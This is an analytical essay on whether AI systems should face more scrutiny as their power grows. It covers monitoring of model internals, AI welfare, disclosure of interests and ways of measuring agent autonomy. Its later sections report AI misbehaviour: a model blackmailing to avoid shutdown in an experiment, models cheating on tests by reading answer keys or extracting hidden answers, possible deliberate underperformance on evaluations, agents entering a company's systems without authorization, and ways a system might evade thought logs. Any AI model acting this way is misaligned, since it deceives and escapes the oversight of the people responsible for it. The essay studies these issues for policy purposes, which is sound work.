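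Some voter may consider almost any fact important, so candidates' protection depends entirely on the exceptions. Devine notes that Schauer never fully explained how to identify them. Illness is a hard case because a condition such as Parkinson's disease is a disability but may also affect whether a president can do the job.

Schauer's argument doesn't depend on how much power an official has, either. Someone voting for a town councillor has the same right to choose her own criteria as someone voting for a president, and the argument doesn't cover officials whom nobody elects.

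Allen found no reason to think that people in public life need intimacy or solitude less than anyone else does, and put the burden of proof on those who say otherwise. A promotion may give other people better reasons to look into someone's life, but it doesn't make the intrusion hurt less. The phrase "privacy shrinks" can confuse these two ideas.

She thought it right to expose serious crimes and some hypocrisy, such as that of a gay politician who campaigns to restrict gay people's rights. She also thought that secret affairs had taken up time that Presidents Kennedy and Clinton could have spent governing, so fear of exposure might do some good. On balance, though, she worried that such exposure would keep good leaders out of office and make Congress waste time investigating its members' sex lives.

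### Relevance to the job

These writers disagree about particular cases, but most would limit disclosure, in some form, to what bears on the job. Allen started from William Galston's proposal that an official's sexual conduct is open to inquiry at least when it relates directly to fitness for office. Thompson (2004), in *Private Life and Public Office*, argued that the needs of the democratic process should determine what officials may keep private. Nagel and Mendus both asked whether Thomas's alleged conduct was relevant, though Nagel thought it was not and Mendus thought it was. Schauer is the exception, because he let each voter decide what is relevant.

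A case from Allen's article shows how the test can separate a scandal from an abuse. Barney Frank, a congressman from Massachusetts, had paid a man for sex and later employed him. In 1990 the House of Representatives reprimanded Frank for using his office to cancel 33 of the man's parking tickets and for trying to shorten the man's probation. Under the test, the abuse was these favours, which concerned Frank's job, rather than the relationship that explained them.

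Relevance also explains much of the extra disclosure that people attribute to power. A contracting officer who buys computers makes few decisions that could affect a farm, so his ethics office has little reason to ask whether he owns one. A president signs laws on farming, computers and almost everything else, so nearly any investment could matter. The president should therefore disclose more because more facts are relevant, even if the president's claim to privacy is as strong as anyone else's. The same reasoning applies to a judge who owns a single share in a company that appears in her court, although she has no power over other companies.

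The relevance test also keeps private some facts that a rule based on power alone might eventually expose. A prime minister's sexual orientation has nothing to do with the job, and winning a larger majority doesn't make it relevant.

But relevance alone can't justify disclosure. A shop cashier's debts are relevant to the risk that he will steal from the till, yet few people would make him publish his bank statements. The likely loss is too small to justify the intrusion, and the shop can count the till instead. Weighing the intrusion against the harm it might prevent requires some estimate of how much harm the person could do, which is one meaning of power. A cashier's debts and a finance minister's may be equally relevant to their jobs, but only the minister's could affect a national budget. The proportionality test from the Lithuanian case takes account of both relevance and seriousness.

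The test is also easy to stretch. If honesty matters in office, a critic can say that lying to a spouse is relevant, and the same argument can extend to almost anything private. Devine notes that many politicians in history behaved badly at home and well in office, so the connection is unreliable. American conflict-of-interest law avoids the problem by defining relevance narrowly, as a financial stake in a particular decision. An ethics officer can usually check for such a stake, but has no comparable test for whether an official's marriage affects their decisions.

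## Do those reasons apply to AI systems?

Weighing an intrusion against the harm it might prevent makes sense only if somebody loses something through the intrusion. A minister loses some privacy when an inspector reads their bank statements, but it is less clear that an AI system loses anything when a developer reads its internals, such as its reasoning trace.

If the system has no moral status, it has no privacy to lose, and reading its trace does not wrong it. The people responsible for it may still owe openness, because the developer chooses how to train the system and the company that runs it chooses what it may do. The scaling principle then applies to them. A developer whose chatbot advises millions of people would owe the public more openness than a student who trains a small model for a class. The developer might reply that publication would give away trade secrets, but that would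 be a claim about the developer's own interests, like AT&T's claim about its pricing data.

If the system may have moral status, reading its internals might wrong it, and whoever reads them needs a reason.

### Doubts about moral status

Few people think current AI systems matter for their own sake. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the standard view. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, a legal paper on the rights future systems could have, judge that today's language models don't meet the leading criteria for personhood.

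Some sceptics expect this never to change. Biological naturalists think that feelings and experiences are processes in living brains, so no computer could have them. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by matching symbols according to a rulebook. His answers could be perfect even though he understood none of them, and Searle thought a computer running a program was in the same position. Computational functionalists disagree and think the right computation would produce feelings and experiences on any hardware. There is no agreed test for consciousness that could settle the matter.

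Other critics object to the consequences of giving AI systems rights. Alexander and Simon cite Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, who worry that rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. That is a reason for legislatures to withhold legal rights, but it doesn't settle whether people could wrong such a system.

### Recording an AI's thoughts

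Chalmers wants researchers to develop "thought logging", a running record of an AI system's goals, its beliefs about the world and the probabilities it assigns. Researchers can already detect some of the concepts active inside a model, but he thinks they need more than that. If the concepts for killing and for humans are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or a ban on killing them. A lending system might represent the fact that banks often refuse loans to a certain group, or it might have refusing them as a goal.

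Chalmers uses "goal" loosely enough that a thermostat has one, because it represents the room's temperature and aims at another. Reading the dial doesn't invade the thermostat's privacy, so a log of an AI system's goals is not evidence that the system has a private life.

Chalmers takes up the ethics of logging at the end of the paper. Logging a person's thoughts without consent would violate their right to privacy. He thinks there may eventually be conscious, fully rational AI systems, and that these could have rights similar to human ones. Logging might then violate their privacy, and people would have to weigh that against benefits such as preventing harm to humans. He leaves open how to strike the balance, and he doesn't suggest that a system's power should affect it.

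In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims listed surveillance, deception and constraint among the safety measures that would raise ethical questions if people used them on humans or animals. They found a moderately strong tension between keeping people safe from AI systems and treating the systems well.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, illustrate the tension with a fictional company called OpenMind. It builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She is conscious and at least as capable as a normal adult. OpenMind tests and alters her until her goals suit the company. Throughout, it monitors her behaviour and thoughts, usually without telling her, because it wants to know how she thinks when she believes nobody is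 watching. Bradley and Saad count this monitoring as one of ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her, and compare it to life under an extreme totalitarian regime.

The story assumes that Emma is conscious and has a mind like ours, which is uncertain for real AI systems. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay building systems like Emma until the ethical problems are resolved. They don't claim that the story predicts how developers will treat AI systems, or that making such a system safe requires mistreating it.

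They also argue that OpenMind can't justify destroying copies of Emma as self-defence, because it created her knowing the danger. This objection is weaker against monitoring. A company that knowingly builds a dangerous system is to blame for the danger, but everyone else still needs protection from it.

### Borrowed power and danger

Accountability for borrowed power, one of the six reasons for asking more openness of the powerful, applies closely to AI agents. Someone who has an agent book a flight lets it use their bank card and email account. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) describes such an agent as the user's means of exercising a right the user already has. The user can therefore ask what the agent did with the card. If a city lets an AI system decide who gets housing benefit, it passes on power it holds on behalf of its residents,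 who have the same claim to an explanation as if a clerk had decided.

An AI system can't be fully accountable, because accountability includes facing consequences, and nobody can vote a program out of office. It can supply a record, but the official who chose to use the system has to answer for the result.

The capacity to do harm applies to AI systems even more easily as a reason for scrutiny, because it never depended on the dangerous thing having a mind. People have reason to check a system that can move money or run laboratory equipment, and the more damage it could do, the more reason they have. AI systems also pose a problem that officials don't, because a company can run thousands of copies of a system that all have the same fault. As with pilots, the capacity to do harm supports inspection more than publication.

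### Consent and control

Ministers choose to enter politics and accept scrutiny when they take office. An AI system has no life before its role, because its developer creates it for the work, and the developer can train it to say that it welcomes monitoring. Bradley and Saad consider whether Emma might agree to surveillance once OpenMind has shaped her mind, and answer that her agreement would count for little if it rested on earlier deception and brainwashing. Consent might count for more if a system could refuse without its developer retraining it until it agreed. If the system has no moral status, its consent doesn't matter, and the argument from accepting a role adds nothing to the case for monitoring it.

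The difference in power between a developer and its AI system may be a reason to give the system more privacy. Schneier thought the stronger party should be open to the weaker one, and the developer is the stronger party because it can read, copy, alter and pause the system. Bradley and Saad describe Emma, OpenMind's system, as "completely under their control". By Schneier's reasoning, OpenMind should explain itself to Emma, for example by telling her when a situation is only a test. That would defeat many safety tests, which work only if the system can't tell it is being tested.

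An AI system can have power over other people while having none over its developer. An enslaved steward on a Roman estate could control the lives of dozens of workers while his owner had complete power over him. An AI system that decides on loans is in a similar position, because applicants can't see how it reached its decision or easily contest it. If privacy should shrink as power grows, the developer should be open about how it treats the system, and the lender should be open about how the system treats applicants. That principle alone doesn't give the developer a reason to read the system's internals.

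Alexander and Simon suggest that courts might treat humans as a vulnerable class that deserves extra protection from AI systems. If they did, the argument would support requiring more openness from those systems.

### Answering back, and being a creation

The argument that public officials can answer back applies less to AI systems. A chatbot talks to millions of people, but its developer decides what it may say, and it can't hold a press conference to correct a false story. This argument also concerns only false stories.

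The argument in *Hale v. Henkel* covered only the state's own creations, so it doesn't show that developers may inspect whatever they create. AI systems aren't creations of the state, but most of the companies that build them are, and investigators can already demand those companies' records, including any logs about their AI systems.

If a legislature made an AI system a legal person, whether the system had to disclose its records would depend on which kind of person it became. Alexander and Simon distinguish corporate persons, which the state creates and can dissolve, from natural persons such as human beings, whose status the state merely recognises. An AI system that was a person only in the corporate sense would have to produce its records, as Braswell's two companies did. The argument wouldn't cover a system that counted as a natural person, just as registering a birth doesn't entitle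 the hospital to read that person's diary.

### A declaration of interests for an AI system

Two of the reasons that carry over, borrowed power and danger, call for much the same information that officials give. They ask who could sway the system's decisions and what it could do. A financial disclosure form translates fairly well:

| What an official reports | Counterpart for an AI system | Who could supply it |
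|---|---|---|
| Employer and outside positions | Who owns it, who runs it and who gives it instructions | The company that runs it |
| Income and gifts | Who pays for its work, including commissions from sellers it recommends | The company that runs it |
| Shares that could sway a decision | What its training rewarded, and any instruction to favour a product | The developer and the company that runs it |
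| Assets and debts | Accounts, computing power and passwords it can use | The company that runs it |
| Trades during the year | New tools, new instructions or a new version of the model | The developer and the company that runs it |

If a city replaced the contracting officer who buys its computers with an AI agent, the agent would own no Nvidia shares. Pattison and colleagues argue that websites should admit agents partly because agents gain no private benefit from using a site on somebody's behalf. But the company that supplies the agent might earn a commission from one manufacturer or have a chipmaker as an investor. The city would need to know this for the same reason it asks a human buyer about shares. Most of the declaration would concern the people behind the agent, so it would resemble a register of beneficial owners as much as a minister's list of assets.

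Pattison and colleagues have already made a detailed proposal for part of this. They want agents to identify themselves and the person who authorised them, so that a website can tell a shopper's assistant from a program that copies pages without permission. If the user could have visited the site anonymously, the agent would show that somebody had authorised it without naming the person. They focus on access to websites and don't ask agents to declare what they own or what their training rewarded.

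That last item would be the hardest to get right. A minister knows which shares she owns, but a developer that knows which behaviour it rewarded in training may not know what goals the system learned. Its declaration could be accurate about the training and still be wrong about the system. Somebody would have to compare it with what the system does, much as a French inspector compares a minister's declarations from different years.

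If the city has told its agent to pay up to €900 for each laptop, publishing that limit would let every seller know they could charge that much. An auditor could see the limit, while the public could see only who instructs the agent and who earns money from its choices.

### Interests and thoughts

Officials must declare their interests, and conflict-of-interest law applies regardless of what they were thinking. A Secretary of Commerce who owns Nvidia shares must stay out of decisions about the company even if she never thinks about the shares. The disclosure laws therefore support openness about an AI system's interests and actions more directly than they support reading its internals.

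Disclosure laws are an incomplete precedent, however, because inspectors could not read ministers' minds and legislatures never had to decide whether they should. The closest thing is the lie detector, which Congress banned most private employers from using in 1988 but left government agencies free to use. American intelligence agencies still test applicants with it. So Congress has allowed a crude and unreliable attempt to look inside people's minds where the possible harm is great.

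There is also evidence that knowing a system's interests isn't enough to predict what it will do. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues in which a model learned that it faced shutdown and could use blackmail to prevent it. Strengthening an internal pattern associated with desperation raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, although the model's goals and situation hadn't changed. In their own tests, Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected answers from the model Gemma 3 27B, which then showed more signs of frustration and broke rules more often. Its rate of reading an answer key rose by 38 percentage points.

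Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor such states whether or not the system has moral status. The evidence is still thin. They tested a single model and call their results preliminary, and the largest effects in the work they survey came from researchers artificially altering a model's internals. But if the finding holds up, a declaration of interests would miss some of what makes a system dangerous. Monitoring might also benefit the system itself if it turned out to have moral status, just as a medical examination can benefit a pilot as well as the passengers.

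Reading a model's internals also has limits. Chalmers notes that reasoning traces often misreport why a model gave an answer and leave out much of its internal processing. He also thinks a sophisticated system could find many ways to evade a thought log. An inspector who relied on internals alone could end up like a reviewer who accepts every entry on a disclosure form without checking it.

### Systems that nobody has verified

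A critic of the scaling principle could argue that every AI system should be fully open until somebody has verified that it is safe, however little it can do. Managers let a junior clerk keep some matters private because they know roughly what people are like and can ask for references. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a new AI system, and a weak one can quickly become powerful if somebody gives it a password. Medicines regulators similarly require evidence of safety for a mild painkiller as well as for a cancer drug.

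The objection is convincing for inspection by developers and independent testers, at least while AI systems probably have no moral status. It doesn't justify openness to everyone, because published logs would reveal users' conversations and a detailed account of how a system works could help criminals misuse it. It also doesn't settle how much scrutiny each system should get. Testers have limited time, as do the inspectors of officials' declarations, so a system's power would still help determine how closely they examine it and whether outsiders join them.

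"Until somebody has verified it" also needs a standard, or the exposure never ends. Developers would have the same incentive as banks to keep checking for too long. Alexander and Simon discuss this problem for dangerous systems that a government has suspended, and suggest regular reviews at which the government would have to justify continuing the suspension. Testers could likewise have to show periodically why they still need full access.

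Inspecting an AI system might wrong it if it has moral status, but nobody could establish that status without inspecting it. Alexander and Simon think any legal test for personhood should require a firm tendency to act morally and the ability to keep promises, which observers can hardly check in a system they have never examined. A sensible rule would be to inspect first and grant privacy later if the system earned it. This would be unfair to a system that deserved privacy from the start, but the less likely that is, the easier the unfairness is to accept.

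### How a court might balance privacy and safety

Alexander and Simon write mainly about turning AI systems off and mention privacy only in passing. They suppose that some future system is a natural person with a right to go on existing, and ask whether American law would still let the government turn it off. They answer that it would, as long as the government only suspended the system. If the government saved the system's current state and its weights (the numbers set during training), it could restart the system later without loss. Suspension would limit the system's liberty, as quarantine limits a patient's, while deletion would end its existence.

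They rely on proportionality, especially its requirement to use the least restrictive measure. They cite Princess Caroline's first case at the European Court of Human Rights as an example of courts weighing rights against each other. They also borrow from American due process law, in which judges decide how much of a hearing someone should get by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest. A system's power would count mainly under the government's interest, since the government has more reason to act quickly against a system that could do more harm.

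For an AI system's internals, the least restrictive measure would probably be a series of steps. A developer could start by logging the system's actions. If the log missed too much, software could scan the internals for signs of danger, and a person would read only the parts it flagged. Unlimited reading would need a stronger reason, and publishing the internals would need an even stronger one. The findings about frustration and desperation suggest that a log of actions alone might reveal a problem too late.

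Alexander and Simon's own scheme involves a good deal of surveillance. A specialised AI system without personhood would watch the AI persons for signs of danger, under legal limits like those that bind the police. The AI persons would also commit to reporting themselves if they detected dangerous goals developing in themselves. This is in tension with the idea that they are natural persons, who can ordinarily refuse to give evidence against themselves. Alexander and Simon could answer that the reports would lead to something like quarantine instead of punishment. But they leave open what should happen to a system that fails to report itself and then hurts someone, and punishing it would raise the self-incrimination problem again.

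### The people in the logs

The people who use AI systems have privacy even if the systems themselves do not. Chalmers compares logging an AI system during a conversation to monitoring somebody's private conversations or journal. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) found that as relationships with AI companions deepened, people came to treat the chats much like a diary and worried more about staff reading them or developers using them for training.

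The principle that privacy shrinks as power grows is harder to apply to AI systems, because a system with more influence usually has more users. A rule that opened a companion app's records further as the app grew more popular would expose the private conversations of more people, most of whom hold no power. Inspectors could help by removing names, but intimate conversations often identify people anyway.

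Some users extend privacy to the AI itself. In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), one woman describes crying with guilt because she had posted intimate conversations online without asking her AI partner. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions. One went to great trouble to connect an email account so that her companion could write to pen pals without her having to see the letters, though the interview didn't establish whether she later read any. Another let her companion write whatever it liked in its diaries and said she rarely interfered, but when it mentioned her occupation in a forum post, she asked it to delete and revise what it had written.

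Feng and colleagues draw a principle from this that they call "protective visibility". Users needn't read what the companion writes for itself, but they should always be able to inspect and correct any record about them, including the system's guesses, and any action that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or a public post. One participant learned the value of overseeing actions after her companion changed files on her computer, and she then restricted it to reading them.

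Ten women from a single social media platform, nearly all in romantic relationships with their companions, are too narrow a sample to show what users in general want. Their restraint is also weak evidence of moral status, since people can respect the privacy of something that has none. One participant said she knew that AI had no consciousness, although her companion felt more and more like a conscious being. The principle is still useful because it applies whether or not the companion matters for its own sake. It also limits the companion's privacy. The woman could leave the letters unread, but they went to real people through an account she had set up, so her companion's privacy couldn't be a reason to exempt them from inspection.

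## How could an AI system's autonomy and influence be measured?

A law can tie an official's disclosure to rank because governments give each post a grade or a title. Nobody grades AI systems that way, so a rule requiring more openness from more powerful systems would need another scale. Researchers have measured autonomy by looking at the user's role, an agent's code, how people use agents, and the difficulty of the tasks a system can finish, but influence is harder to quantify.

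### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by what the user does while the agent works.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
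| 4 | Approver | Steps in only if the agent is stuck or needs approval for an important action |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang imagine giving one agent the same request at every level of autonomy, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At level 1 the user decides what to look up and the agent suggests search terms. At level 5 the agent plans the research, downloads the data and writes the whole report. The model and its tools stay the same, so they treat autonomy as a choice the developer makes, separate from the system's capability.

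The levels don't account for the stakes, so an agent that sorts holiday photos could be at level 5. They can also exaggerate small differences. If an agent can earn money on its own once its user clicks "approve", it is about as risky as one that needs no click. The "user" may also be another AI system, so a low level doesn't guarantee that a human is supervising.

To check a developer's claim, an outside body would run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reached the pass mark, it would count as level 5. If it failed, a helper would offer approvals, then advice, then more and more help until the agent passed. The body would issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate, and the developer would have to renew it after changing the model, the tools or the setting.

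This test fits the definition poorly because it measures how little help an agent needs, which is closer to capability. A capable agent designed to share work with the user might pass the test without help and be rated level 5.

### The agent's code

Inspectors could instead read the software that connects a language model to its tools, without running a possibly dangerous agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular framework for making agents. Three researchers graded each application as lower, middle or higher on five features: the actions it can take, the computing environment it runs in, how its agents interact, whether it consults a human and how easily people can monitor it. Eight of the ten could run code, which allows almost any action a computer can perform. Seven got the highest grade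 for acting without consulting the user.

The researchers used a statistic called Fleiss' kappa to measure how closely their grades agreed. It is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, the feature that matters most to a rule about power. By contrast, two inspectors reading an official's pay slip would hardly ever disagree about the official's pay grade.

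A setting in the code can also overstate how much human oversight an agent has. AutoGen lets a developer require an agent to ask for human input after every step, but if the developer has also written an automatic reply, the agent can continue after a delay when nobody answers.

### What users allow

Anthropic has studied how much independence people actually give AI agents. Its coding agent, Claude Code, typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of these turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier.

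New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, so they would wrongly appear careless under a law that counted approvals. One product can therefore operate at several levels of autonomy in a single day, and Anthropic concludes that autonomy is a property of a deployment (a particular use in a particular setting), not of a model.

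Anthropic also had Claude score nearly a million actions by its customers' agents for autonomy and risk, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine checks on whether computer systems were working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Under a rule based only on autonomy, the system checks would get more scrutiny than the chemical handling.

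These scores are only rough comparisons because Claude was grading the use of Claude, privacy rules kept staff from reading most of the underlying data, and the method couldn't distinguish real actions from simulated ones. Claude also tended to label actions as involving a human when they didn't, so Anthropic's estimate that 73% of actions had a human in the loop is probably too high.

### The time horizon

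METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of what agents can do, the 50% time horizon. A system's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR usually pays professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. METR assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls linearly with the logarithm of human time.

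Suppose a model's log-odds of completing a task are 2 − log₂(t), where t is the time the task takes a human in hours. For a one-hour task the log-odds are 2, a success rate of about 88%. For a four-hour task they are 0, a success rate of 50%, so the model's time horizon is four hours. For a 16-hour task the success rate is about 12%.

METR says its time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent can work unsupervised. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, but people rarely let Claude Code work for even 45 minutes at a stretch. The horizon is therefore closer to an upper limit on what somebody could delegate than to a measure of how much autonomy a system has.

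The number is also imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model could solve some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

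In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three results, depending on how it treats the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
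| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not call any of these numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. If a law put every system above 16 hours in a stricter tier, GPT-5.6 Sol would be in that tier under the other two methods but not under METR's usual one.

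Even a precise figure wouldn't work like a pay scale, because multiplying a task's length by the same amount doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

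The tasks also favour work that a computer can mark. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that very few of them penalise mistakes, whereas an error in a real job can be expensive. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real work.

METR's latest results partly support the critics. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one that asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR staff judged none of the designs useful. This matters for a rule about power because senior officials mostly exercise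 judgement, and a long time horizon on coding tasks is little evidence of good judgement.

### Measuring influence

The simplest measure of influence is the number of users, which EU law uses to identify very large online platforms. This count leaves out people who are affected by a system without using it. For example, a bank's loan model might have 50 users, all employees, and decide on a million applications.

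Another measure is what the system has permission to do, such as reading files, sending messages or spending money. Permissions that look harmless individually can be significant in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes counting an agent's own permissions and those of other agents it could influence.

Parisel first assigns a distance to every pair of items in a company's systems. The distance is 0.5 if they share only the company and 0.125 if they share a department, and each further level they share divides the distance by four. He then multiplies the distance by a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2. Because this factor can at most double the distance, a link between departments always scores higher than a link within one.

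Suppose an invoice agent can write to a finance folder that a payroll agent reads, and the payroll agent also reads staff records in another department. The distance from the folder to the records is at least 0.5. If the company's threshold is 0.3, the invoice agent's "effective autonomy" includes everything the payroll agent may do. The calculation is designed to be cautious, and it doesn't show that the invoice agent actually steers the payroll agent. The company also chooses the threshold, so the result partly depends on how much risk it is willing to accept.

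Measuring whether an agent's actions can be reversed adds information that its permissions don't provide, because two agents with equal access may do very different damage. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible (emailing a customer, for example), but that is still about 8,000 actions. A simple count of them gives an awkward email the same weight as the loss of someone's life savings.

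A regulator could also measure the share of an organisation's decisions that an AI system leads. Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so they were not independent. The share also depends on how the company weights each decision, because 100 small choices about code may matter less than one about which model to build.

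METR checked a related claim during 11 weeks inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that human researchers remained in control. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is a reason not to build a legal scale on what people say about themselves. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, although Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that estimate, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

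An AI system's autonomy, users and permissions depend on how it is deployed. The same model can help a child with homework and approve a bank's loans. A system can also behave differently in different settings. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a Claude agent that ran a vending machine fairly well in Anthropic's offices after several improvements. At The Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

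### Authority and reach

A list of permissions records what a system is allowed to do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing entered a real company's computer systems without authorization. A list of their permissions would not have shown that they could do this, and neither would Parisel's calculation, which starts from the same list.

A measure of an AI system's influence needs to separately record the authority people have granted it and the reach testers find when they try to get past its limits. Testers can establish the first by reading the system's settings. The second takes more work and is never certain, because a failed attempt to break out may only mean that the testers didn't think of the right method. An official's rank is a similarly incomplete measure of influence, since an adviser with no formal powers may control what a minister reads.

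### The thresholds in existing law

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act doesn't use "agent" as a legal category. The Act defines AI systems as having "varying levels of autonomy" but doesn't set tiers by level. Its main numerical threshold is the amount of computing used in training. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations counts as posing systemic risk, and the European Commission can add other models to this group. Providers of these models have extra duties.

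California and Illinois use the developer's revenue as a measure. In California, the strictest duties apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

Training compute and revenue are easier to check than autonomy because companies keep records of their income and their spending on computing. But they are weak guides to power. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up in capability growth at Anthropic, so capabilities can improve faster without it. Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of what its model can do.

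All these thresholds also apply to the developer, so a city that gave an agent control of its housing benefits would cross none of them, however many tenants depended on it. The AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, comes closer to measuring influence and places some duties on the organisation using the system. But many agents fall outside the list, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028.

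### Three invented systems

The scores below compare three hypothetical systems: a companion app with 40 million users that can only chat, an agent that monitors one small company's servers overnight and restarts them if they fail, and an agent that pays housing benefit to 60,000 households after an official approves each batch. The autonomy scores follow the five levels. The others are rough judgements from 1 to 5, with higher numbers for more power.

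| | Companion app | Server monitor | Benefits agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Reach | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Difficulty of undoing its actions | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Scale | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| **Scores added** | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| **Scores multiplied** | 15 | 10 | 192 |
| **Highest single score** | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The server monitor scores highest on autonomy, the companion app on scale, and the benefits agent on reach and on the difficulty of undoing its actions. The benefits agent ranks first overall whether the scores are added or multiplied. But a law covering any system that scores 5 on at least one measure would include the other two and miss the benefits agent, which could leave a family unable to pay its rent. Lowering the threshold to 4 would cover all three and treat them alike.

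Adding or multiplying the levels of different measures is hard to defend because it assumes that the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from level 4 to level 5, which nobody has shown. A legislature could avoid the problem by attaching a different duty to each measure. For example, it might require an inspection of an agent's permissions if the agent has wide reach, and a public statement about who runs and pays for a system if it has many users. American disclosure rules for officials already combine pay and duties in a similar way.

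### Gaming the thresholds

Companies will adjust to any threshold the law sets. A developer could stop training a model just below a computing threshold, or move the model into a small subsidiary to stay under a revenue threshold. California blocks the second tactic by counting the revenue of affiliated companies.

Autonomy levels are easier to game. A developer could add an "approve" button and claim level 4, but if users clicked it without reading, the agent would in effect be at level 5. Feng, McDonald and Zhang worry about such rubber-stamping. An inspector could check how often users refuse or interrupt, as Anthropic did, and disregard the button if nobody ever declines.

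A company could also divide one powerful agent into five weaker ones. Parisel's method partly addresses this by counting agents together if they can influence one another. He also wants companies to set the threshold without considering their agents' current permissions. Otherwise, a company that gave one agent enormous access could use it to justify a higher threshold for the rest.

An AI system may itself distort the measurement. METR's usual method counts cheating as failure, so a model that cheats often can look weaker than it is and be placed in a lower tier. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. A system that recognised a test might do badly on purpose, and evaluators couldn't tell this from its score alone.

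Inspectors also need access, which developers control. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol because it drew on confidential information. METR says their review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A company would have much more reason to withhold approval if its legal duties depended on the result.
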